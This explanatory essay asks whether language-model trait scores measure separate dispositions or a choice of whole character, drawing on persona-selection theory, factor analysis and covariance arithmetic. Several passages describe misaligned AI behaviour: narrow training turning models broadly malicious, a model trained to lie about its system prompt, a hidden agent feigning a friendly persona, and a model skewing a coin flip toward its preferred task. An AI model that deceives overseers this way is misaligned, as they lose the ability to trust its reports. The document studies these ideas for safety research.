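# Do trait scores in language models measure separate dispositions or a choice of character?

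## What is a trait score, and what could it be measuring?

A trait score is a number for how strongly a language model shows a trait such as honesty, warmth or caution. These scores inform safety assessments and help researchers judge whether a model can stand in for human participants. Scores for different traits often rise and fall together. This could be because the model has separate dispositions that are linked, or because the scores all depend on which character the model is playing.

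Suppose a researcher scores one chat model from 0 to 100 on three traits under four system prompts, which are instructions that come ahead of the conversation and tell the model how to behave. These are illustrative numbers, not results:

| System prompt | Honesty | Warmth | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 76 | 72 |
| Kindly schoolteacher | 90 | 92 | 80 |
| Stern auditor | 92 | 40 | 84 |
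| Ruthless villain | 20 | 12 | 16 |

All three scores collapse under the villain prompt. The model may have three separate dispositions, each of which the prompt lowered. Or the prompt may have made a single change, replacing the character the model was enacting with a cruel and reckless liar. A character in this sense is a whole profile of traits, beliefs and manner. The first explanation treats honesty as a separate disposition, a trait that can vary, or that someone can change, while the model's other traits stay the same. The second, character selection, holds that prompts and training mainly change which character a model enacts, and that its traits change as a result. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the character view to models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, arguing that they have acquired the dispositions of a character rather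 than a collection of isolated errors.

The difference changes what an honesty score of 88 means. If honesty is a separate disposition, a developer can expect the score to stay roughly the same until something affects honesty in particular. If character selection is right, the score describes whichever character the model was enacting during the test, and it stops applying once a prompt or further training brings in another. Good scores for warmth and caution would then add little reassurance about honesty, because all three scores would reflect the same choice of character.

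*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a real case close to the invented one. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice personality test with and without a single made-up word in its system prompt, which the model had learned in training. Without the word, the model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the Dark Triad. Adding the word raised all three scores to near the top of the scale. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness hardly moved. A single change of character is a simpler explanation for these seven shifts than seven separate changes, but the results don't prove it, because the training that gave the word its meaning could have tied it to several traits at once.

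### How a model comes to enact a character

A language model is a large neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides its training into two phases. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, articles and websites. Fine-tuning, or post-training, then trains the base model on much less material, such as example conversations or people's feedback on its answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves more as its developer wants.

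Pre-training text contains all sorts of speakers, and a network that can predict what a pirate would say next can also write as a pirate. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this is why a base model can play many characters, and post-training teaches it to play one in particular, the Assistant. The Assistant is the helpful, honest and harmless AI that a chat model enacts by default.

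A system prompt can make a model play other characters. Unlike fine-tuning, it changes only the text from which the model predicts, not the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt. The models did not always comply. Sometimes a model took on a few attributes of the role while still calling itself an AI, and sometimes it declined the role, so an AI judge sorted the answers.

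Trait scores are especially hard to interpret when a model is asked to play a villain. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models struggle most to portray villainous traits that contradict their training in helpfulness and honesty, such as deceit and selfishness. So if a model's honesty score drops only a little under a villain prompt, its honesty may have held up against the prompt, or the model may never have properly taken on the role.

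### Three ways to get a number

The easiest way to score a model is to give it a questionnaire. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) gave three models the HEXACO inventory, which has 100 statements that a person rates from 1 to 5 by how much they agree. Averaging the answers to groups of items gives six trait scores, including honesty-humility and agreeableness. Some items are worded in the opposite direction to the trait, so the scorer reverses those answers before averaging. For example, the neuroticism scale used in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) counts agreement with "I worry about things" towards the trait and agreement with "I keep my cool" against it. Feng and colleagues also told each model to act as someone high or low in one trait. The score for that trait moved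 in the intended direction, and scores for traits that the prompt had not mentioned also moved.

A second method rates what a model does rather than what it reports about itself. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, wrote at least 100 test questions for each of 24 traits and had another language model judge the answers. The judge first decided whether an answer gave any evidence about the trait, then scored it from 0 to 100. When a different model re-scored 1,200 of the answers, the two judges agreed closely (a rank correlation of .92, where 1 means an identical ordering). That rules out errors peculiar to one judge, but not a bias that both share. The researchers only spot-checked the scores against human ratings.

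The third method uses the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday scenarios as characters from each end of a scale, such as joyful–miserable. They averaged the 3,584 activations at one layer over each set of responses, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. To score a new text on the trait, they fed it through the model and measured how closely its average activations matched that direction.

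Geng and colleagues tried this on lines spoken by 256 fictional characters whom they had not used to build the directions. The profiles agreed with human ratings of those characters at a median correlation of .33 over 385 scales. The two disagreed where a character's speech and conduct differ. Little John's blunt lines, for example, scored as cold and self-interested, whereas human raters see him as a warm companion. The score reflects how the words come across. Since a good liar sounds honest, this is a serious limitation for a trait like honesty.

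These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about things chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and compared the models' answers with ratings of their behaviour by 151 people. The average correlation between self-report and human rating was .09. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain a figure that low, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 or more. Llama 4 Maverick scored as slightly less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, but the human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average for guardedness. An "honesty score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

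### A correlation needs a population

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when things that score above average on one trait tend to score above average on another, negative when they tend to score below average on the other, and close to zero when the two traits have no consistent linear relation. The things being scored are the population, and changing the population can reverse the correlation's sign. Across the four prompts in the table above, honesty and warmth correlate at .78. Without the villain, they correlate at −.68, because the auditor is the most honest of the remaining three and also the coldest.

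Researchers who study human personality compute correlations across a sample of people. With language models, it is less obvious what the population is. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, note that nobody knows whether a model is more like one individual or like a whole population from which each answer is drawn. In practice, researchers have computed correlations over four kinds of population.

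Trait scores can be correlated across a set of different models. Contreras used 25 models from 17 developers, so the correlations reflect anything that differs between them, including size, pre-training text and fine-tuning. In the self-reports, guardedness was nearly unrelated to the questionnaire's other four traits, with no correlation stronger than .09 in either direction.

Another is a single model under different prompts, as in the villain example and in the study by Feng and colleagues. The parameters stay fixed, so differences in the scores must come from the prompt or from chance in sampling.

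Researchers can also compare copies of one model that have been fine-tuned differently. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) trained copies on individual Dark Triad traits and then gave them a questionnaire. Copies trained towards Machiavellianism averaged 4.22 on that trait, against 2.73 for the unmodified models. Their psychopathy score also rose, from 2.16 to 3.86, and their narcissism score rose from 2.65 to 3.60. A change in a trait that was not the target is called spillover. Psychopathy rose more than Machiavellianism did, though it started from a lower baseline.

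Finally, a study can sample one model repeatedly under one prompt. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so its answers to the same questionnaire can differ between runs. Peereboom and colleagues collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, varying only how much randomness they allowed. One model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items every time. A score that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so the researchers had to drop that model from the analysis.

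Two traits can easily be correlated in one of these populations and not in another. Honesty and warmth might be correlated across prompts, because a prompt that makes the model play a villain lowers both, but uncorrelated across repeated samples under one prompt, because the character stays much the same.

Some published correlations between traits involve none of the four. For example, Geng and colleagues correlate two trait directions across the 3,584 activations. This measures how similar the two directions are inside the network, but not whether models or characters that score high on one trait also score high on the other.

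### Factors, loadings and discriminant validity

Psychologists can't observe extraversion directly. They see that people who start conversations also tend to make friends quickly, and they infer a common cause. A quantity inferred from the pattern of observed scores is called a latent variable. A factor is a latent variable that accounts for correlations among several scores and is continuous, so a person or model can have more or less of it. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few factors that would reproduce the correlations in the data.

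A score's loading measures how strongly the score is related to a factor. In the simplest case, with a single factor and every score on a common scale, the loading is the correlation between the score and the factor. If two traits have only the factor in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so loadings of .9 and .8 give a correlation of .72.

Hunter and colleagues ran such an analysis on 19 traits, using 73 to 89 versions of each of three models, some prompted and some fine-tuned. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance. Agreeableness (loading .88) and caring about the user (.83) fell on one factor, while honesty-humility (.92) and cooperation (.78) fell on another. This appears to count against the idea that honesty and warmth scores measure the same thing, but part of the separation comes from the form of factor analysis used, which keeps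 the factors uncorrelated.

Finding a factor does not by itself show whether a model has separate dispositions or selects a character. If a model could enact only kind characters and cruel ones, warmth and honesty would both load on a factor running from cruel to kind. A single disposition that influenced both warm and honest behaviour would give the same loadings. There may also be no factor. On a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits, Peereboom and colleagues found that the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not correlate with one another well enough to justify any factor analysis, although averaging those answers would still have produced a psychopathy score.

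Two scores with different names may still measure the same thing. Evidence that they measure different traits is called discriminant validity. A common check takes the ratio of the correlations between items from different scales to the correlations between items within each scale. If the ratio is close to 1, the two scales are hardly distinguishable, and many researchers treat anything above .85 as a failure.

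Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, applied this check to workplace questionnaires completed by 263 Lithuanian employees. Of 12 pairs of subscales, 4 failed, so the scales were not fully distinct even in people. The researchers then had 37 language models answer as 100 of the same employees, based on short profiles. On average, 67% of the pairs failed. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) found a larger gap between people and models for one pair of measures. Two tests of reflective thinking correlate at .36 in people, but at .88 to .97 across the characters that models enacted in three runs. Most of the other pairs in that study had roughly the same correlation as in people.

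## Why think that prompts and training choose among whole characters?

The idea of character selection grew out of a disagreement about what kind of system a language model is. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, writers on the risks of advanced AI in the 2010s mostly had three kinds in mind. An agent pursues a goal without further human help, a genie carries out an order, then waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a pseudonymous writer called Janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that GPT models are none of these. A GPT model continues a text the way such a text would probably go, so it can write as an agent, a genie, an oracle or anybody else. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra.

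Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Physics governs everything a student does in an exam, but a failing grade is evidence about what the student knows, not about physics. Another student may pass under the same laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from a model shows what one character knew in one setting, and a different prompt may produce a character who answers correctly. If the comparison holds for traits as well as knowledge, a lie in a model's output is evidence about the character who told it and only weak evidence about the network.

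### Why a text predictor would learn characters

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason why training on next-token prediction could produce this ability. The training text as a whole contradicts itself because its writers disagree, but a single document is mostly consistent because it usually has one author with one set of beliefs. Working out what sort of person wrote the beginning of a document therefore helps to predict how it continues. For example, an author who believes that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, and predicting the rest of the document well requires guessing what they are.

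Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed a set of statements A, a third believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements by one author, with no label for the author's type. After training a small network on the articles, Andreas could read the author's type from the network's activations halfway through a new article with 98% accuracy. The inferred type also controlled what the network wrote next. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for articles by authors who believed A, it produced statements from A 89% of the time.

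In this toy world an author's type fixes all of the author's beliefs, so inferring the type amounts to choosing a whole character. Real authors don't fit types so neatly, and another of Andreas's examples is closer to a single trait. Researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was positive. The unit's value predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at either extreme made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The network represented one attitude of the author in a form that the researchers could change directly. Andreas's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect that models represent authors and that traits which go together in authors will tend to go together in models, but it doesn't show that those traits can only change together.

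### Many characters held open at once

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chat model is more like an improvising actor than one following a script, because nothing fixes its character in advance. At any point many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, each with some probability, and every new line makes some of them less likely.

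Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of 20 questions. A person who thinks of an object will normally stick to it while the other player guesses. A model told to think of an object can instead make each answer fit the earlier ones without settling on an object. If the guesser gives up, it names one that fits all the answers. A user can check this by regenerating the last reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues add that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Many current models do write out their reasoning before they answer.

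A personality questionnaire may work similarly. If the first few answers happen to be those of an anxious person, most of the characters still consistent with the text are anxious, so later answers will tend to agree with the earlier ones. A second run with the same prompt could produce a different character. The consistency within one run would then be real, but it would be a property of the character the model had settled into during that run.

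Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing behaviour and take no position on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to these characters. They concentrate on base models, which have not been fine-tuned. Neither they nor Janus explains in detail how further training affects the range of characters.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) supplied that part in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three are researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they present their account as a statement of ideas others had already discussed.

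In Marks and colleagues' theory, pre-training gives a model a character library, which is a probability distribution over the characters it can enact. The library includes rival hypotheses about the Assistant, who might turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence. Each training example pairs an input with a response, and it raises the probability of characters who would have given that response and lowers that of characters who would not. The result is a posterior distribution, meaning one that takes the evidence into account. Because it is still a distribution, the prompt and the randomness in sampling continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears. To predict what a chat model will do, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what the Assistant would do, given the traits that the model has come to attribute to that character.

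Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much one example could matter. Suppose that a model's library contains only two versions of the Assistant, with a 90% chance of the helpful one and a 10% chance of the malicious one. A training example then shows the Assistant slipping a security flaw into some code, although the user had asked only for working code. The helpful character would do this with probability 0.02 and the malicious character with probability 0.5. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the behaviour, then dividing by the total of 0.068, gives the new shares:

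| Character | Share before | Probability of the insecure code | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 0.02 | 0.018 | 26% |
| Malicious | 10% | 0.50 | 0.050 | 74% |

The malicious character was 25 times as likely to write the code, so the odds in its favour rise 25-fold, from 1:9 to 25:9. A second independent example of the same kind would raise its probability to about 99%.

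Now suppose the user had asked for the same insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Both characters would supply it, so the example favours neither, and the malicious share stays at 10%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why narrow training on bad behaviour can make a model broadly harmful, and why requesting that behaviour in the training prompt can prevent this. They compare training without and with the request to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

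The update also changes traits unrelated to code. If the helpful character scores 90 for honesty and the malicious one scores 15, the model's average honesty score falls from about 83 to about 35, even though both characters are as honest as before and neither would score 35.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on which characters the library contains. It might also contain a third version of the Assistant, a well-meaning but careless programmer, with starting shares of 80% helpful, 10% malicious and 10% careless. If the careless programmer is as likely as the malicious character to write insecure code, the malicious share rises to only 43%, and the careless share also rises to 43%. The same training would then lower the honesty score much less. The theory makes a definite prediction only if we already know roughly what is in the library, and a critic could fairly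 complain that almost any result will fit some library chosen afterwards.

Some predictions seem firm enough to test. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. The developer could train the model to reply either that it doesn't know what the prompt contains or that it can't reveal it. Both replies protect the prompt, but the first is untrue. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the untrue reply will produce an Assistant more willing to lie in general. If honesty about the system prompt were a separate disposition, the lying could stay confined to that subject.

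It's also doubtful that fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule closely. Marks and colleagues judge a strict version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only reweights what the base model already contained, to be somewhat too strong for the evidence. For instance, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appear to gain a new ability. In their own theory, fine-tuning can add new skills, and the model learns that the Assistant has them.

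### Characters as bundles of traits

Part of the evidence for the theory is that chat models describe themselves as human in ways that developers would be unlikely to train for. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. Anthropic says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked this behaviour. This is good evidence that the Assistant draws on the people in the pre-training text, but it doesn't show that the Assistant takes its traits from them in complete sets.

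The theory that prompts and training choose among whole characters depends on how traits are distributed in the pre-training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that are correlated in that data. Training that brings out some traits in a bundle should therefore bring out the others too. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* gives the example of a model trained to predict the output of three people, including Larry, who is rude and impulsive. If Larry is the only rude one, training the model to be ruder amounts to training it to be more like him, so it should also become more impulsive.

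With millions of people in the data instead of three, many are rude without being impulsive. The two traits are then linked only to a degree, and a developer who trains for rudeness should get only as much impulsiveness as usually comes with it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes the Assistant as roughly a recombination of existing personas, which fits poorly with the idea of choosing a whole character. If post-training can take patience from one source and bluntness from another, then traits can be separated to some extent, and the theory predicts that some combinations will be harder to produce than others. Separate dispositions with links of varying strength would produce much the same pattern. The Center acknowledges that the idea of a persona may turn out to be imprecise.

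### What the theory does not claim

In Marks and colleagues' account, training leaves a distribution over possible Assistant characters, and a conversation can shift it further, so the Assistant need not be one coherent character that behaves the same everywhere. For instance, a prompt filled with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests is strong evidence that this particular Assistant agrees to everything. They also allow that a model may not always stay in character. When a user asks a chat model to repeat one word many times, the output can break down into something resembling raw pre-training text.

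Marks and colleagues also expect the model to portray the Assistant imperfectly. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered no, then apologised and said yes. No ordinary person behaves like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine two inconsistent ideas about the Assistant, that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that it knows the answers. They compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions. This explanation is plausible, but if the theory can attribute any uncharacteristic behaviour to a poor performance, such behaviour can never count as evidence against it.

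*R$^2$A* (2026) calls the two steps selection, which determines the character that applies, and realisation, which turns that character into behaviour. A low honesty score could come from either step. The model may have selected a dishonest character, or it may have selected an honest one and portrayed it badly, for example by inventing a source it could not check. These two causes would need different remedies, and a single score does not distinguish between them.

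### Is there anything behind the character?

The largest question Marks and colleagues leave open is whether the Assistant's traits fully explain a chat model's behaviour. They describe a range of possibilities, and a trait score would mean something different under each.

The network might have goals of its own and play the Assistant only because that serves those goals. People often picture this as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Honesty and warmth scores would then measure a performance. Both might stay high through every test and fall together once the performance stopped being useful. Character selection also predicts that the scores would rise and fall together, but for a different reason.

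The opposite extreme, which Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, is that the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. On this view, trait scores describe only the character. In a looser version, training can also add simple changes that apply to every character, such as a filter that blocks sexual content. Such a filter would act as a separate disposition, because it would stay the same while the characters and their other traits changed.

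Something like this may already exist. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about producing anthrax, with no sign of a conversation with an assistant, and the model changed the subject every time. It was cautious even though it was not writing in the Assistant's voice. They suggest that some of the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, which would also explain the result.

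Training might also produce something between the two extremes, a mechanism that switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to enact an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob answers truthfully that he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked. Both characters could then earn perfect honesty scores even though the system as a whole withheld information it contained.

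The evidence so far rules out only the extreme positions. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. If a hidden agent with steady goals were in control, one might expect some sign of it there. But pure prediction doesn't fit all the results either. In another test, the user's message said a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and the model had to continue the user's sentence with the result. In one version it wrote "heads", which led to the task it preferred, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances.

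*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* objects more generally to treating the Assistant as one role among many. A pure simulator could play the Assistant or John F. Kennedy equally well. But once a model's outputs have consequences that affect it, an accurate picture of itself predicts those consequences better than a false one. Training should therefore favour an accurate, coherent self-image, such as "I am a language model" rather than "I am Kennedy". If this is right, some of the Assistant's traits may be much harder to replace than a prompted character's. The objection should get stronger as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that score well. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training could weaken their theory, although they had not noticed its predictions of behaviour getting worse during 2025.

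### Does the model have the traits, or the character?

Andreas argues that a network trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs should not be expected to hold its own belief about a given proposition. Only the writers it models in a given context have beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues likewise deny that the simulator has beliefs or goals. Their view makes honesty harder to score, because a judge has to compare a statement with what the character believes, and so has to decide which character is speaking. For example, a model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. The statement is false but not a lie, because a well-informed person speaking in 2018 would have said the same.

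Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think that some characters are more substantial than this picture suggests. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable, recognisable profile of beliefs, values and traits that recurs. The Assistant qualifies, and so does the malicious character that appears after some kinds of narrow training. Charles Darwin does not qualify, because a model can write convincingly as Darwin while its internal record of which statements are true stays largely the same. They also cite a finding that the Assistant still refuses harmful requests when it plays Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, but a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not refuse them.

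This offers another way to read results that seem to show separate traits. If a villain prompt makes a model cold but leaves its caution unchanged, warmth and caution could be separate dispositions, or the coldness may belong to the role and the caution to the Assistant playing it. To tell which, a researcher would need to change the underlying character, perhaps by fine-tuning, and see whether caution then fell as well.

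Philosophers have proposed several other things that a model's apparent beliefs and traits might belong to. According to Beckmann and Butlin, David Chalmers rejects the model itself, partly because its behavior varies so much between contexts. He prefers the whole thread of a conversation, even if the provider switches models partway through. Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest existing proposal is the virtual instance, which is one model as it runs in one conversation. They add two candidates, the stretch of a conversation during which a single persona is active and the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona wherever it appears.

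The candidates differ on what happens when a character changes mid-conversation. In one experiment, a long exchange about a model's inner experience gradually moved it from the ordinary Assistant to a character who claimed to be conscious. If the bearer is the virtual instance, one individual changed personality, as the railway worker Phineas Gage did after an iron rod passed through his brain. If the bearer is a stretch of conversation with one persona, a second individual took over from the first. Beckmann and Butlin do not decide between these answers, but they see a difficulty for the second because the newcomer has access to everything the model had worked out while the earlier persona was active.

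A tester has to assume something about which conversations a score applies to, even without settling the philosophy. If honesty belongs to the model, tests under a hundred different prompts all measure the same thing, and a wide spread in scores means that the model is inconsistently honest. If it belongs to a persona that recurs across conversations, a good score for the Assistant should hold wherever the Assistant is active, but only there. If it belongs to one stretch of one conversation, the score covers only the exchange that the tester saw, unless the tester can show that the same character is still active later.

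## What would character selection predict about correlations between traits?

Character selection, as Marks and colleagues describe it, leaves many questions open, including how many characters a model can enact and how consistently it enacts them. A strict version makes the simplest possible assumption about each, so its predictions follow by arithmetic. This version is almost certainly too simple, but looser versions are hard to test because they fit so many results.

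### A strict version

Suppose a model draws one character from its library before a test and enacts that character until the test ends. Each character has its own average score on each trait. An observed score is that average plus noise from the wording of the questions and the random choice of tokens. If the noise is independent across traits, honesty and warmth scores can be correlated only through the choice of character.

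Covariance measures how far two scores vary together. For each case, multiply the first score's distance from its average by the second score's distance from its average, then average these products. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation. If X and Y are scores for two different traits, and E means "the average of", the covariance is also equal to:

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] E[Y]

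Now let C be the character, and let E[X | C] be the average of X for that character. Within a single character, the average of XY is the covariance inside that character plus the product of the character's two averages. Averaging over all the characters gives:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | C)] + E[E[X | C] E[Y | C]] − E[X] E[Y]

The last two terms have the same form as the first formula, with the characters' averages in place of the individual scores. They are therefore the covariance of those averages:

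Cov(X, Y) = Cov(E[X | C], E[Y | C]) + E[Cov(X, Y | C)]

By the law of total covariance, the covariance between two trait scores is the sum of two terms. The law holds for any scores and any way of dividing up a population, so it requires no assumptions about language models. The first term is the covariance between characters' average scores, which is positive if the more honest characters also tend to be the warmer ones. The second is the average covariance within characters. Strict selection makes the second term zero for any two different traits. It would be positive if some mechanism made a model warmer whenever it was being more honest, whichever character it was enacting.

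### Two characters and three traits

Suppose that a library contains only a decent character and a crooked one, each equally likely, and that the noise in every score has a standard deviation of 10. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then has two sources:

| | Honesty | Warmth | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent character's average | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Crooked character's average | 20 | 30 | 40 |
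| Variance from the choice of character | 900 | 400 | 100 |
| Variance from noise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total variance | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |

All three traits average 50 over the two characters. The decent character is 30 points above average for honesty and 20 above for warmth, and the product is 600. The crooked character is below average by the same amounts, so its product is also 600, and the covariance is 600. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two traits' variances, 1,000 × 500, gives a correlation of about .85 between honesty and warmth. The same steps give .67 for honesty and caution and .63 for warmth and caution. Within either character, all three correlations are zero.

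All three correlations have a single cause, the choice of character. Those involving caution are lower because that choice accounts for only half of the variance in caution, compared with 90% for honesty. A researcher who found these correlations might wrongly conclude that honesty and warmth have a special connection that caution lacks.

Suppose that training makes the model enact the decent character every time. Average honesty rises by 30 points, warmth by 20 and caution by 10, whichever trait the developer was trying to raise. A developer who wanted only 10 more points of caution would also get 30 more points of honesty. If training went halfway, so that the decent character appeared 75% of the time, the averages would rise by 15, 10 and 5. The ratio stays at 3:2:1 because, with this library, the averages depend only on how often the model enacts the decent character.

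The total correlation is a poor guide to whether the strict version is true. Suppose that honesty and warmth are also linked within each character, with a correlation of .5 between their noise. The total correlation would rise only from .85 to .92, which a small study could easily miss, while the correlation within each character would rise from zero to .5. A link that selection can't explain is therefore easiest to detect within a single character.

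### Selection without correlation

A different library of characters can remove the correlation. Suppose it contains four equally likely characters, one for each combination of honest or dishonest with warm or cold, and the averages are still 80 or 20 for honesty and 70 or 30 for warmth. The product of the deviations from the mean is +600 for the honest, warm character and the dishonest, cold one, and −600 for the other two, so the covariance is zero. The choice of character still accounts for 90% of the variance in honesty and 80% of the variance in warmth.

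If training on honesty makes the two honest characters equally likely and rules out the others, honesty rises by 30 points and warmth doesn't change. Honesty would look like a separate disposition to an outside observer, even though the model has only changed characters. A zero correlation is therefore not evidence against selection unless there is independent reason to think the library links the two traits.

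Most libraries would fall between these examples. Suppose that the honest, warm character and the dishonest, cold one each have a 40% chance, and the two mixed characters have 10% each. Honesty and warmth then correlate at .51. If training keeps only the honest characters, in their existing proportions, the model plays a warm character 80% of the time. Average warmth rises by 12 points, compared with 20 when the library had only the decent and crooked characters.

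The number of characters limits how many dimensions the covariance between them can have. With two characters, the average trait scores move along a single line, from one character's profile to the other's. Three characters form a triangle, which has two dimensions. In general, K characters produce at most K − 1 dimensions, because their differences from the overall average, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero, so the last character's difference can be calculated from the others.

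Two characters therefore always produce one general factor, but a larger set can produce more than one. Hunter and colleagues found three factors that were nearly the same in all three of their models. Every match scored at least .92, on a scale where 1 means identical loadings and .85 is the usual standard for treating two factors as the same. If strict selection produced those factors, the models must have been choosing among at least four characters. This is plausible, since Lu and colleagues prompted models to play 275 roles. With that many characters and only a few dozen traits, selection could produce any pattern of correlations. To test the theory, researchers therefore have to compare correlations from different populations or change the model and see what happens.

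### Correlations should depend on which characters are sampled

Under strict selection, the correlation between honesty and warmth depends on which characters a study samples. Both the way those characters combine the two traits and the distance between them matter. If the decent and crooked characters were half as far apart on both traits, with the same noise, the correlation would fall from .85 to .59. A study that uses heroes and villains should therefore find stronger correlations than one that uses librarians and accountants.

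*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reports correlations between trait scores across models prompted to show particular traits. The researchers wrote their own personality test for language models, and the correlations followed the pattern psychologists find in people but were stronger. They suspect this was because each prompt asked for a trait outright. Strict selection could explain that effect, since asking a model to be extremely disagreeable probably selects a character more extreme than most human volunteers. But a model with separate, linked dispositions could behave in much the same way if pushing one trait to its limit also shifted the others.

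### Correlations should shrink within one character

If the character is held fixed, strict selection predicts correlations of zero, because differences between characters can no longer make answers vary together. This applies to two questions about the same trait as well as to different traits, because each answer would differ from the character's average answer to that question only by independent noise. The weak correlations between answers in Peereboom and colleagues' repeated samples fit this prediction if each model enacted nearly the same character every time. But answers that reflected no character at all would also be weakly correlated.

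*Stable Personas* (2026) measured how much scores vary when a model plays an assigned character. The researchers gave several models personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD, along with a default version, and repeated each conversation 50 times. The persona accounted for 92% of the variance in the models' self-reported ADHD scores. Differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for about 7%, and the choice of model for less than 1%. Observers' ratings of the conversations gave similar figures, although the choice of model mattered slightly more.

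The 92% is close to the 90% for honesty in the two-character example, so the example's noise is not unrealistically small. But the prompts specified what the test measured, so a large share for the persona is unsurprising. A single ADHD score also can't show whether different traits still correlate within one persona. Even if scores vary little within a persona, that variation could be strongly correlated across traits.

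A test of this prediction also has to keep the character almost constant. If a prompt produced the decent character in 95% of conversations and the crooked one in 5%, the correlation between honesty and warmth would still be .52. If the crooked character appeared in only 1%, the correlation would be .19. A moderate correlation under a single prompt could therefore mean that the two traits are linked within a character, or that the model occasionally switched characters. The individual scores would help distinguish these cases, because in the second a few conversations would have very low scores on both traits and the rest would show no relation between them.

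*Latent variables analysis in person-oriented research* (2023) warns that, in studies of people, results from factor analysis of a whole population often do not represent its subpopulations at all. Similarly, a factor that describes the differences between characters may be no guide to how one character varies from day to day.

### Traits that go together in text should go together in models

If a model learned its characters from text, the covariance of traits between characters should follow the combinations of traits in that text. Marks and colleagues explain unexpected effects of training by asking what else is likely to be true of a person who behaves as the training examples do. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Old bird names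 and the number of states are unrelated in meaning, but they go together because the same people would have written both.

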